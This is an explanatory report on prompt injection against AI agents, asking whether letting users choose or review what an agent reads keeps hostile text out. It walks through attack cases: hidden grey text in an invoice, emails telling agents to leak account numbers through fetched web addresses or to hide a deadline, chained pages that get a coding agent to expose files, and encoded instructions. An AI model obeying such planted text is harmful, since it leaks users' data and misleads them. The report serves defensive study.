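# The human as gatekeeper for the content an AI agent reads

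## Why it matters what text an AI agent reads

Some AI products let a document, web page or email reach the language model only after the user chooses to attach a file, paste text or approve a page. Others let the software fetch content on its own. This difference matters for security because an outsider can write text that changes what an AI system does when it reads that text. Requiring the user to act first may help keep such text out. How well this works depends on how AI systems handle text and on what people notice and decide when prompted to choose.

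### Agents and their context

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a user's task. The user states the task, the model chooses a step, and the surrounding software performs it by calling a tool, such as one that searches a mailbox, opens a file, runs a command or sends a message. The result goes back to the model, which chooses the next step, and this repeats until the task is done.

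A model's context is all the text and images it has when it produces its next output. An agent's context grows quickly. It includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and whatever the tools have returned, which may include pages and emails by people the user has never met. Much of that is untrusted content, meaning material written or alterable by someone whom neither the user nor the developer has reason to trust. Most untrusted content is harmless. A product review or a comment in a shared file counts as untrusted regardless of its wording, because the term describes who could have written or changed it.

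The user's request and any retrieved documents reach the model as one long sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. Markers show where the request ends and a document begins, and developers train models to give the user's words more authority than the document's, but this learned tendency can fail. An ordinary language model processes the request and the document through the same mechanism. It has no equivalent of the separate slot through which a database can take a customer's name without ever running it as a command.

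A developer also can't simply forbid documents to influence what the agent does. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026), a mathematical treatment of agent defences, gives the example of a calendar assistant that answers emailed meeting requests. The assistant is useless unless a stranger's email can affect what it does. Ordinary documents also contain many legitimate instructions ("pay by 30 June", "quote this reference"), and sometimes the user wants the agent to follow them.

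Prompt injection is an attack in which text the model reads as content contains instructions that the model then follows. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes it as social engineering and compares it to phishing, with the AI system in place of the person a fraudulent email tries to trick. Researchers often call the attack *indirect* when the instructions arrive inside a document or web page, because the attacker never talks to the model.

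### An invoice with one extra line

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to summarise an invoice from a stationery supplier. The file lists forty boxes of paper, a total and a due date. It also includes a request, in small grey type under the bank details, for any AI assistant summarising the invoice to mention that the supplier also sells printer ink.

The agent calls a tool that extracts the text from the file. The extraction removes type size and colour, so the grey line looks the same as the total and the due date. The extracted text is added to the context after the bookkeeper's request. When the model writes its summary, it may leave the line out or report that the invoice contains a note addressed to AI systems, and either would be fine. But it may also comply with the note and end the summary with a sentence about printer ink. The bookkeeper never noticed the grey type and so has no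 reason to wonder where that sentence came from.

Nobody has lost anything, but the supplier has written part of an answer that the bookkeeper takes to be the agent's own. Someone could use the same method to insert a more harmful instruction, such as to report a different bank account or, if the agent has tools, to take an action. In one of Dongol's examples, a user asks for a summary of an email that contains an instruction to fetch a web address with the user's account number at the end. Fetching the address is enough to send the number to whoever runs the site.

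The victim of an attack may see no sign of it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email in the inbox contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack works, the user gets a plausible summary and misses the deadline. Most agent products log the agent's tool use, but the logs are long and complicated, and few people could find the problem by reading them.

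### Three places for a defence

A defence can apply when content enters the context, when the model interprets it, or when the agent tries to act on it. Developers commonly combine these defences. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing defences in much the same way, and Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes safeguards for each stage of a prompt's lifecycle.

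A filter can look for suspicious instructions in incoming text and delete them before they reach the model. In the invoice case, it would remove the grey line. Filters catch crude attacks, but OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that they usually miss well-developed ones, which read like normal business correspondence. It gives the example of a polite email about restructuring materials, with a list of action items and a request that the assistant look up an employee's name and address and submit them to an outside system. The attack worked half the time in testing. To recognise such a message as an attack, a filter would have to determine that the restructuring was made up, which OpenAI likens to detecting a lie.

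During interpretation, the defence depends on how the model handles the text. Developers train models to disregard instructions in documents, and some also mark or encode outside text to help the model recognise it. The invoice's grey line would still reach the context, but the model would not act on it.

Software outside the model can permit or refuse each action the agent tries to take. For example, it might block the agent from sending email once the agent has opened an outside document. Even if the grey line then fooled the model completely, the agent could not send an email. But an agent whose task is to read an email and answer it cannot work under that rule. Some systems make finer decisions using provenance labels, which are machine-kept records of where content came from or how far to trust its source.

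A user gate here means a design in which outside content reaches the model only after the user deliberately acts to let it in. At the point of entry, a person does the job a filter would do, so the person's judgement needs testing.

### Admitting content and approving an action

Many products also ask the user to confirm what the agent is about to do. This differs from a user gate, where the user decides what the agent reads, though in both cases the user clicks a button.

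Someone who approves an agent's action judges a specific step, such as sending a message to a particular address or buying an item at a particular price. OpenAI advises users to check these details, including any information the agent would share, before they confirm. By then, hostile text may already be in the agent's context and may have shaped the proposed action. The user can still stop the harm by noticing that the recipient is wrong.

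A person who decides whether an agent may read a document has to judge it before the agent has proposed any action. If a bookkeeper attaches an invoice, for example, its text stays in the context and can affect the summary, the next answer and any tool use later in the session. Letting the agent read the file is therefore a much vaguer permission than approving one payment.

Each check misses things the other could catch. A confirmation box before every email and purchase doesn't stop the agent from writing a summary with the wrong bank account in it, because nobody asks the user to confirm a summary. A user gate could have kept that invoice out if the bookkeeper had known to refuse it. A bookkeeper who lets the invoice in can still refuse a strange payment.

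How well an approval protects equally careful users also depends on what it covers. Dongol compares two versions of an email agent. In one, the user's approval permits the next message whatever it contains. An injected instruction that takes effect between the approval and the sending can make the agent use that permission to send out private data instead of the reply the user wanted. In the other version, the approval covers only the exact text of the reply, and the monitor blocks a message with any other content.

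With some permission prompts, the user approves an action and admits content at the same time. When an agent asks whether it may open a web page, a user who agrees approves the request to that address and also lets the agent read whatever the page contains. At that point, neither the user nor the agent has seen more than the address.

### How vulnerable current models are

If models reliably ignored instructions in documents, there would be little point in having a human screen what an agent reads. Models got much better at ignoring them in 2026, though results depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries.

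Dziemian and colleagues report on a large public competition, run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded. An attack counted as a success only if it produced the harmful action and left no trace in the agent's final reply. Every model failed at least some of the time, and the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants knew more than most real attackers do, because they could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to trigger.

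Later models do better on tests of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios, a result highlighted in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. On a more general Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against the preceding model, Opus 4.8.

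A November study from Google DeepMind, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), used sixteen AI agents as the attacker. They shared notes and had up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. The attacker's goals were harmless and unrelated to the user's task. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to book a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make it log a set of vital signs in a health tracker. With Gemini 4 Argon running the attack, the same model as the target resisted in 66 of the 100 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 10, and three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, resisted in one each.

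These figures are consistent with the low ones. Kurakin and colleagues note that fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from the Gray Swan competition succeed against recent Gemini models. Those attacks are fixed, whereas the swarm kept adjusting its text to the target's responses. When weaker Gemini models ran the swarm, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all or very nearly all scenarios over the first 150 tries. Two features of the study also limit what it implies about theft or sabotage. The Gemini models ran without the defences that Google places around them, and a model may go along with a pointless request, such as the invoice's line about printer ink, but refuse a damaging one.

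Agents that work through a computer's command line can't avoid reading configuration files, error messages and other people's notes to do their work. Nguyen and colleagues hid instructions in such places and tested 19 models. Attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%. The average is a poor guide to the best current systems because the models tested include some as old as GPT-3.5 Turbo, but many people run agents on older or smaller models.

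Even a low attack success rate can be too high for an agent that reads all day. *AgentCanary* (2026), another test framework for agents, attributes the danger of injected content mainly to its persistence and scale, and less to the success of any single attempt. For example, if each hostile document had a 0.5% chance of working, independently of the others, an attacker who got an agent to read a hundred of them would have about a 39% chance of at least one success. Willison (2026), writing about an assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts, accepted that training had made these attacks much harder but still advised against deploying a system in which one success could do irreversible damage.

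### Has the attacker lost the way in?

A user gate should reduce the number of hostile documents an agent reads. An attacker who plants instructions on a web page can no longer just wait for an agent to find them, because the page can't affect the agent until a user chooses to bring it in. This hinders attacks that rely on agents reading widely and unattended.

The invoice is a harder case. The agent can read it only if the bookkeeper attaches it, and the bookkeeper does so without hesitation because the agent's job is to summarise invoices. The invoice came from a known supplier and concerns a real order. If somebody has tampered with it, the attacker needed only a document that the bookkeeper had a reason to use. OpenAI's comparison with phishing applies almost literally here, since the attack depends on a person acting on something that arrived from outside. Researchers have spent years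 measuring how often people do this.

If only the user can give an AI agent content to read, an attacker either can no longer reach the agent or must persuade the user to pass the content on, which may take no more than sending an ordinary file. Which of these is true depends first on what the product asks the user to do, and on how much of the content the user can see when doing it.

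## Products in which a person decides what the model reads

Some products only ask the user to pick a file by name. The most demanding design asks the user to read a web page before the model does. Sharing a browser tab and approving a web address fall between the two. Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, has offered all of these, and its documentation is detailed enough to trace what each click allows the model to read. An AI session in VS Code runs inside a *harness*, the software that coordinates the model, its context and its tools. The editor supports several harnesses, and not all of them give the user the same control over what the model reads.

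### Attaching, pasting and mentioning

A VS Code user can drag a file into the chat, pick it from a menu, or type # and the file's name. A small label for the file appears in the prompt, and the model gets the file's text. Users can attach a file without opening it, so they can attach documents they have never read. Pasting gives the user a better view of the text, at least when the passage is short, but someone who pastes three hundred lines of error output probably hasn't read them all.

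VS Code's *Add context to chat* describes a fuller preview for items from GitHub, the code-hosting site. When the user hovers over an attached bug report, the editor shows its title, status and description. But pasting a bug report's web address into the prompt attaches the report, so a user who only meant to mention it may have given the model its text.

When a user attaches part of a web page, the model can receive text that the user can't see. VS Code has a built-in browser in which the user can click part of a page to attach it. The model then gets the underlying HTML and styling along with a screenshot, and the HTML can contain text that the page never displays. A screenshot alone would leave out fully hidden text, but it would still include the grey line on the stationery invoice.

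None of these acts controls what else the agent may read. According to VS Code's *Understand context in AI agents*, the agent searches the project folder, reads files and runs commands as it works, and the results go into its context. The file open in the editor may go in too. An attachment mainly affects where the agent looks first. *@ mentions and context*, from the competing editor Cursor, likewise recommends mentions to users who already know which files are relevant. Visual Studio, a separate program from VS Code, automatically adds the active file and any selected text to the context.

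VS Code has a gate for project files, but it covers the whole folder. According to VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, an unfamiliar project opens in a restricted mode that disables agents until the user decides to trust it. That one decision lets agents read everything in the folder, including any files that strangers have contributed.

### Resources, prompts and tools

Many agents get outside data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to other software. For example, if the maker of a calendar service writes an MCP server for it, any application that supports the protocol can use the calendar. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), from the July revision of the specification, divides what a server offers into three types by who controls them. The user controls *prompts*, which are templates the user picks from a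 menu or calls with a slash command. The application controls *resources*, which are data such as file contents. The model controls *tools*, which are functions it can call.

The Model Context Protocol allows applications to let users choose resources, which resemble attachments, but it doesn't require this or prescribe an interface. An application may let the user pick resources from a list or search for them, or it may include them automatically, using its own rules or the model's selection. Two applications can therefore connect to the same calendar server and both follow the standard, while only one asks the user before the model reads an event.

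Current applications differ in how content reaches the model. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user can mention resources with @, according to a developer's notes titled *MCP Tools, Resources & Prompts*. In VS Code, connecting a service loads nothing by itself, but the agent can then retrieve data from it, and the results enter the context as tool output without anyone selecting them.

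Even a prompt gives the user less control than the specification's wording suggests. The user decides when to run it, but the server's author wrote the template, and the application adds the server's messages to the conversation. The protocol's documentation advises developers to show users the template. A user who sees only a menu entry such as "Plan a vacation" doesn't know what text the model will receive.

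That entry comes from a worked example in the official Model Context Protocol documentation. The user picks it, fills in dates and a budget, and selects a calendar, some travel preferences and the record of an earlier trip. The model then calls tools to search for flights and hotels and to check the weather, and reads what they return. The user has to confirm the booking, but by then the model has already read any text in the hotel listings. The calendar may also contain other people's writing, since many calendar services display invitations sent by outsiders.

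### Sharing a browser tab

A VS Code agent can't read a browser page that the user has opened unless the user shares it. According to VS Code's *Use browser tools with agents*, the user clicks "Share with Agent" and confirms, and an indicator stays visible while the agent has access. Another click ends the sharing immediately. The user has the page on screen when deciding whether to share it, which gives them more information than a file name would.

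Still, the model can receive more than the user sees, including labels meant for screen readers and error messages from the browser's console. The agent can also click, type and follow links, so it may read pages that weren't on screen when the user agreed. It works inside the user's existing session on that site, with its cookies and sign-in.

This gate mainly protects the user's accounts. It does little to keep hostile text out, because the agent can open its own pages in a separate session without the user's cookies. When GitHub (2026) announced the general release of these browser tools in July, it also described lists that let administrators restrict which sites agents can reach. Those lists limit incoming content whether or not the user shares a tab.

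Browsers for the general public require less of the user. Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome* explains that opening the Gemini assistant shares the current tab by default. Unless they have changed the default, users share that page even when they open Gemini to ask about something else. Chrome marks a shared tab with a glowing underline, and the user can remove the tab or turn the default off. The user must select any other tabs to share, and Google allows up to ten.

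OpenAI's Atlas browser lets ChatGPT read page content on any site the user hasn't disabled. Windows Report's *Chrome lets Google AI Mode automatically access open tabs* describes a similar setting in a test version of Chrome, where relevant open tabs are shared automatically unless they're from sites the user has excluded. With a block list, the user has to think of the dangerous sites in advance. People may well remember to add their bank for privacy, but they can't list an attacker's page they have never heard of.

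### Naming a web address

A VS Code user can also put a web address in the prompt and ask the agent to read the page. The editor shows the user the address and asks for confirmation before it contacts an outside site. If the user agrees, the model receives whatever the site sends back.

VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes how far an approval extends in the Copilot harness, the one Microsoft recommends. The default choice allows a single fetch, but the user can instead approve the site for the rest of the session or permanently. Approving example.com this way covers every page on it, but not its subdomains or the same site over an unencrypted connection. If a developer permanently approves a discussion forum to read one answer, the agent can later read any other post there without asking.

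The user can also choose "Assisted permissions", a mode in which a language model reviews each tool call and the user decides only on those the model doesn't approve. "Allow all" removes the confirmations.

Anthropic offers a web fetch tool to developers who build on its Claude models. Claude decides when to use the tool, which restricts the web addresses it can open without asking anyone to click. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, an address must have already appeared in a user message, in the result of a tool that the developer's own software runs, or in the results of an earlier search or fetch. The tool refuses any address that Claude has composed itself.

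The rule is meant to stop data from leaving. In Dongol's example, an email tells the agent to open a web address with the user's account number added to the end. The rule would block this attack because the full address has never appeared in the conversation.

The rule does not always tie a fetch to something the user wrote. Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, initially hoped it would, but objected that "user messages" often contain text by other people. The developer's program fills in the part of each request that the system labels as the user's. An email assistant might put both the user's question and the full text of an incoming email there. If the email contains an address, the tool treats it as one the user provided, even if the user has never seen it. The results of the developer's own tools raise the same problem, since one of those tools may have fetched the email. Some products even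 let a web link fill in the prompt box, so a person can submit someone else's words by hand.

Willison's objection doesn't affect the ban on composed addresses, which he considers the most useful part of the rule. A test of the consumer Claude app found the same restriction there. But an attacker could still put two addresses in an email and tell Claude to open the first if the user is in debt and the second otherwise. The ban allows both because they have appeared in the conversation, and the attacker learns the answer from which one gets a visit. Anthropic warns that some risk remains and suggests limiting the tool to domains known to be safe. Willison calls such a list a much stronger control, as long as nobody can use a site on it to pass data out, which is hard to guarantee.

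The rule only loosely limits what Claude reads. Once Claude has fetched a page that the user named, it may also open any page whose address appears in the retrieved text. If the developer has also switched on web search, the user can ask a question without naming any address and let Claude choose among the results. Whether the user sees any of this depends on the developer's application.

A user who reads the page beforehand may still see a different version from the one Claude receives, because the tool stores copies of pages to save time.

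### Reading the page before the model does

VS Code's *October 2025 (version 1.106)* (2025) introduced "post-approval", which lets the user review outside data before the model can use it. Web fetches already had an approval step for the address, and post-approval added a separate one for the fetched text.

If a developer asks the agent to consult a migration guide for a software library, VS Code first shows the address and asks for permission to contact the site. This *request approval* guards against data leaks. If an earlier prompt injection has put a password into the address, the developer can notice it and refuse. If the developer agrees, the editor downloads the page but asks again before adding its text to the chat. This *response approval* guards against prompt injection. A developer who finds instructions to an AI system in the comments under the guide can reject the page before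 the model reads it.

A site can be safe to send a request to and still contain text by strangers, so the two dangers need separate checks. In VS Code, approving a request never approves its response. The editor contacts sites on the user's list of trusted domains without asking, but it still shows the user the response. For any site, the user can choose to approve requests automatically and keep reviewing responses, or to skip both checks.

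Of the designs described here, only this one pauses for the user to decide on the text itself. A careful user could notice the grey line on the invoice if the preview includes it.

The main drawback is the time it takes to read the content. Anthropic estimates that an average web page has about 2,500 tokens and a large documentation page about 25,000. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need seven or eight minutes to read the first and an hour and a quarter to read the second. An agent may fetch several such pages for one task. Most users will skim, and VS Code lets them skip the review entirely by approving a tool "without reviewing result".

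The review also had gaps from the start. It applied to VS Code's own fetch tool and to MCP tools with a flag marking them as dealing with outside systems. MCP tools without the flag didn't trigger it. Terminal commands can also download a page, but they have their own approval rules, which govern whether a command may run.

Microsoft is phasing out the harness that lets users approve responses from web pages. VS Code's *Choose an agent harness* describes this older harness, called Local, as deprecated, with removal set for February 2027, and tells users to move to the Copilot harness. In Copilot's built-in web fetch, the user approves contact with an address but gets no separate prompt to review the response before the model uses it, according to VS Code's security guidance. Developers who move therefore lose the check against prompt injection, though they still have the one against data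 leaving.

Microsoft's stated reasons for preferring the Copilot harness, which are unrelated to this check, include a shared foundation across its Copilot products and sessions that continue after the user closes the editor window. Such sessions may be hard to combine with response approval, because an agent working in the background would have to stop at every page until somebody came back to read it.

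The same guidance tells users to treat returned content as data, not as authorisation for unrelated actions. That advice can help a person judge what the agent proposes next, but it doesn't stop the model from reading the page.

A developer who wants to read a page first can still open it in a browser and paste the relevant passage into the prompt. The model then receives only what the developer copied, unless the agent asks to fetch the rest and the developer agrees.

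## Theory: what a user's choice can and cannot vouch for

Long before AI agents existed, security researchers argued that software should get its permissions from what users choose to do. Their work is the best case for a user gate, but it was a response to untrustworthy programs, and a hostile document poses a different danger.

### Picking a file as permission

Yee (2004), in *Aligning Security and Usability*, describes two ways for software to involve a person in a security decision. In *security by admonition*, the computer interrupts the user with a warning or an "Are you sure?" when a program tries to do something. The user has to judge the program's request, often without knowing why it has come up. In *security by designation*, the system treats an action the user already has to take for the task as permission. Someone who attaches a photo to an email doesn't have to state separately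 that the recipient may see it.

Yee applies this to the dialog box in which users pick a file. On the desktop systems of 2004, a program could open any of the user's files. The dialog returned the name of the file the user had picked, and the program used its general access to open it. Yee proposes removing that access. The operating system would run the dialog and pass the program a connection to the chosen file, and the program could open no other documents. Users would notice no difference, but a program infected with a virus could no longer search the disk.

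Roesner, Kohno and colleagues (2012), in *User-Driven Access Control*, extended the idea to cameras, locations, clipboards and other things that belong to the user. In their prototype, an app reserves space on its screen for a button that the operating system draws and controls. A click on the camera button lets the app take one picture. The button works only after it has been fully visible in one place for a fifth of a second, so an app can't cover it with a misleading label or make it appear just as the user is about to click there.

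The team checked this design against known browser security flaws that involved access to the user's own resources. It would have prevented 36 of 44 in Chrome and 25 of 26 in Firefox. Most apps could also have worked within it, since only five of 100 popular Android apps needed permanent access to such a resource.

A user's choice is a good basis for permission to read. The user knows which file the task needs, and the operating system can make sure that the click is genuine. An agent limited to the files a user chooses could read one invoice and nothing else in the bookkeeper's folder. If an attacker took control of the agent through text in the invoice, they could steal little. Attaching a file in VS Code doesn't provide this protection, since the agent can still read other project files by itself.

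### A genuine click on a hostile file

Both designs protect the user's files from a program. In prompt injection the threat runs the other way, from a malicious file to a benign program. Roesner and colleagues recognise that an attacker might pass malicious content from one application to another, but set this aside as a separate research problem.

The browser figures include six Chrome flaws involving content that the user moved between applications, such as copied text with a script inside it. The design prevented none of them, because the user had chosen to move the content. It did prevent one of two similar flaws in Firefox, but only because it kept the search feature separate from the page.

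A genuine click can also come from a user who has been tricked. Roesner and colleagues imagine a game that tells players to press Ctrl-V to win. Ctrl-V is the shortcut for pasting, so a player who presses it gives the game whatever is on the clipboard.

Yee's discussion of email worms comes closer to the agent's problem. Worms such as MyDoom spread because the same double-click could open a document or launch a program, so people who only wanted to read an attachment ended up running it. Yee suggested that a double-click should launch software only from the folder where the user keeps installed applications, and should just display anything else. This would help because documents are usually inert. But a language model has no safe equivalent of displaying a document. An agent has to read the invoice to summarise it, and the hidden instruction can take effect as soon as the agent reads it.

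Yee also concedes that designation doesn't work against phishing. A customer who clicks a link in a fake PayPal email hasn't specified any address, so the browser can't determine whether the customer wanted PayPal or an imitation whose name ends in "i" instead of "l". The bookkeeper's position is a little better because the bookkeeper does specify a file, but somebody else decided what the file would contain.

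### Integrity and endorsement

In computer security, *confidentiality* concerns whether an agent may read a file, and *integrity*, the trustworthiness of data, concerns whether it can rely on the file. The two are independent. A secret memo can be full of errors, for example, and anyone may read an accurate timetable.

*Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) traces the usual treatment of integrity to a model Kenneth Biba developed in the 1970s. Secrecy rules stop information from flowing from secret places to public ones. Biba reversed them to stop information from flowing from untrusted places to trusted ones. Under the strictest version, a trusted program may not read untrusted data. A milder version lets the program read the data but then treats the program as no more trustworthy than the least trustworthy thing it has read.

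Some recent defences for agents apply the milder version as a form of information-flow control, in which rules enforced outside the model limit what labelled data may influence or where it may go. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses two integrity labels, trusted and untrusted, and counts anything derived from both kinds of data as untrusted. Once a stranger's invoice has entered the agent's context, the agent's next decisions therefore count as untrusted too.

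Without exceptions, such rules would make most software useless. An online shop, for example, has to act on orders from strangers. Designers therefore allow *endorsement*, a decision to treat content as more trustworthy than its origin alone would justify. If choosing a file counted as a sound endorsement, a user gate would justify greater trust in the file's content as well as grant permission to read it.

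Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, give an example in which endorsement is justified. A service holds new data that it must not release before a certain time, but it relies on the time stated in each request, so anyone can get the data early by lying. If the operator instead adopts a policy that lets requesters state any time that has already passed, the program can check the stated time against its own clock and endorse it if it is in the past. The requester still affects what the service releases, but only in a way that the policy permits.

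Picking a file involves no such check. Software could check some parts of an invoice, for example by comparing the total with the purchase order, and then endorse the total. Free text is much harder to check because the software would have to establish that nothing in the text could lead the agent to act against the user's wishes, and filters already struggle to do this.

Cecchetti and colleagues add a condition called *transparent endorsement*, under which a system should endorse information only if whoever supplied it could also have read it. Despite its name, the condition doesn't require anybody to have looked at the content.

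One of their examples is a sealed-bid auction between Alice and Bob. Bob can't read Alice's bid, but a flaw in the protocol lets him submit "Alice's bid plus one" without learning the number. If the auctioneer endorses this as an ordinary bid, Bob can always win with the smallest possible winning bid. Transparent endorsement rules this out, because Bob's bid contains information he couldn't read. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real–Ideal Paradigm* (2026) explains the condition as requiring that the endorsed value contain nothing its supplier didn't already know.

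A hostile invoice satisfies this condition because the attacker wrote the grey line and can read the whole document. Transparent endorsement stops outsiders from exploiting secrets they can't see, which is a danger in auctions and password checks, but it doesn't protect against a document whose author knows what it says.

The system that Cecchetti and colleagues designed also requires that a program endorse data only at a point that untrusted data hasn't influenced, and a user's choice may fail this requirement. Labels can track such influence inside a program, but not in a person's reasoning. A bookkeeper who looks up last year's contract and attaches it has probably acted independently of any attacker. One who attaches an invoice because an email demanded payment by Friday has acted at the sender's prompting. Agent defences such as that of Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user is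 trustworthy, so they would treat the two choices alike. If the requirement extended to people, it would disallow the second choice, which is the kind an attacker who sends lures depends on.

### "Read this", "believe this" and "obey this"

A user who attaches a file may want the agent to do at least three different things with it. A bookkeeper who asks for a summary of an invoice wants the agent to read it. A bookkeeper who asks the agent to pay the invoice also wants it to believe the amount and the bank details. Someone who attaches a printer manual and asks the agent to set up the printer wants it to obey the manual's instructions. Attaching the file looks the same in each case, so the agent has to work out from the rest of the request what the user wants.

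Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), researchers at Microsoft and two universities, classify prompt injection attacks in *The Devil is in the Context*. They show that whether an agent should follow an instruction in a document depends heavily on what the user asked for. Suppose a document says "Send the completed report to the address below." An agent asked for a summary should treat that sentence as something to report, but if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, the sentence is a legitimate command. Even then, Chang and colleagues argue, the document's authority extends only as far as the user's task and the system's policies allow.

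The major laboratories' written rules treat an attachment as material to read, not instructions to follow, unless the user indicates otherwise. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, give quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs no authority by default. A model should treat any instructions in them as information unless the user explicitly delegates authority to them. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should not directly follow instructions in an email that a user shares, but should take their presence into account when deciding how to act on the user's guidance.

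Under either document, attaching the invoice gives the grey line no authority over the agent, though models don't always follow these rules. If a user pastes an email into a prompt without quotation marks, the model also has to infer where the user's words end and the sender's begin.

Some systems let the user endorse content as well as permit the agent to read it. In the agent built by Kolluri and colleagues, the user can relabel an untrusted email as trusted when the agent opens it. If the email lists ten tasks, this one decision lets the agent carry out all ten, when it would otherwise have to ask for approval ten times.

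That saves a lot of clicking, but it combines "believe this" with "obey this". With only two labels, the system can't record that the user accepts the dates in the email but doesn't want the agent to follow its instructions. If the email contained an eleventh task in small grey type, the endorsement would cover it too.

*APEX* (2026), another proposed defence for agents, keeps the two more separate. Drawing on Askarov and Myers, it checks whether the user's task authorises an action and, separately, whether the task endorses the information the action uses. An email to a supplier might pass the first check but fail the second if the agent took the address from a passage the task gave it no reason to use.

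Some attacks could satisfy both requirements. For example, a user may ask the agent to answer an email using the earlier messages in the thread. An attacker who wrote one of those messages can influence the reply, even though the agent sends it to the right person and uses only the material it was supposed to use. *APEX* excludes such cases from its threat model because the gap lies in what the user authorised. A user gate has the same gap whenever the user wants the agent to believe the document.

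### What a reviewer has to see and understand

A user who reads a document before admitting it could, in principle, provide a check that choosing it unread does not. Chang and colleagues classify attacks along nine dimensions, two of which amount to conditions for this review to work. The review screen must show what the model will receive, and the reviewer must be able to interpret it.

The first condition fails when an attacker puts an instruction in an HTML comment, which a browser doesn't display but the model may receive. Whether text is hidden depends on the program the reviewer uses to view it. File metadata, for example, may be visible in only some programs.

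Even when the screen shows everything, the reviewer may not understand it. Chang and colleagues give the example of an instruction written in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into letters, digits and a few symbols. Many models can decode it, but few reviewers can. An ordinary sentence in a language the reviewer doesn't know causes the same problem. A cautious user may still reject a block of unexplained encoded text because it looks suspicious.

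The two conditions can conflict. A designer could satisfy the first by showing the page's full HTML, but that might bury one hostile sentence in thousands of lines of formatting code. A cleaned-up version would be easier to read, but the model would have to receive that same version, or the hidden text could still reach it.

A reviewer may also see and understand every word and still approve text that contains an attack, because the instruction looks like a normal part of the document. The attacker can also split the instruction across pages. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, a web page tells a coding agent to make the user's files available through a server on the same computer and then open a second page. The second page tells the agent to open the server to the public internet and send its address to the attacker. A user who reviews one page at a time may not realise what the instructions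 do together.

Researchers studying endorsement by users have mostly left these problems for later. In their tests, Kolluri and colleagues assume that a human reviewer would stop any consequential action caused by an injection. They warn that attackers might manipulate the information shown to the user, and suggest that review screens display where data came from and how far the system trusts it. This would help a user who doesn't recognise the sender, but it would help less with an invoice sent from a familiar supplier's hacked account.

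### How much can choosing and checking reduce the risk?

A simple calculation separates the benefit of reading fewer items from the benefit of human judgement:

expected compromises = items read × share malicious × (1 − share caught) × attack success rate

The share caught is the proportion of malicious items that the user recognises and keeps out. The attack success rate applies to the malicious items that get through. The numbers below are invented, and the attack success rate is 0.05 in every row.

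| Situation | Items read per day | Share malicious | Share caught | Expected compromises per day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent reads automatically | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.05 |
| User chooses the items | 50 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| User chooses and catches a tenth of attacks | 50 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.00225 |
| Attackers send lures, user catches none | 50 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.05 |

An agent that reads 1,000 items a day is compromised every 20 days on average. If the user instead selects 50 items a day by hand, the average rises to 400 days, even if the user recognises none of the attacks. Catching a tenth of the attacks extends it only to about 444 days, so nearly all the benefit in this example comes from reading less.

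Software could deliver much of that benefit without asking anyone to choose. A developer could limit the agent to 50 items a day, or to a short list of sources. A person may be better at choosing the 50 items that matter, but that mainly makes the agent more useful. It makes the agent safer only if the person's selection is also less likely to include an attack.

The user's selection may well be more likely to include a malicious item, since attackers can send things users want to select, such as invoices, job applications and error reports. If attackers raise the malicious share of the selected items from 0.001 to 0.02, the expected number of compromises returns to 0.05 a day. The user would then have to catch 95% of the attacks to bring it back down to 0.0025.

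The formula also overstates the benefit of human review, because it assumes that the attacks a user catches are as dangerous as the ones the user misses. Suppose half of all attacks are crude and never succeed, while the other half are well made and succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate is still 0.05. If the user catches a fifth of the crude attacks and none of the others, the share caught is 0.1, as in the table's third row. But the expected number of compromises stays at 0.0025, because none of the attacks the user caught would have succeeded.

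A review screen could therefore catch a sizable share of attacks but prevent very little harm. To estimate its value, researchers would need to know how many attacks people notice and whether those include the ones that would have worked.

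## Experiments: do people catch malicious text and commands?

The study that comes closest to testing a user gate had only 15 participants. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked them to review README files, which explain what a software project does and how to install it. Coding agents often follow a README's instructions when they set up a project. The researchers had added an instruction to each file meant to make an agent give away private data, and none of the participants identified any of these instructions.

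Each participant reviewed three files, for 45 reviews in total. The task was to point out sentences that might need "clarification, revision, or removal" to make the file clearer or more complete. Kao and colleagues didn't mention security in the task description because they wanted to know what people notice when nobody has told them to look for an attack. Participants reported nothing abnormal in 24 reviews and complained only about grammar or odd phrasing in 18. In the other three, they expressed vague unease but didn't point to the injected instruction.

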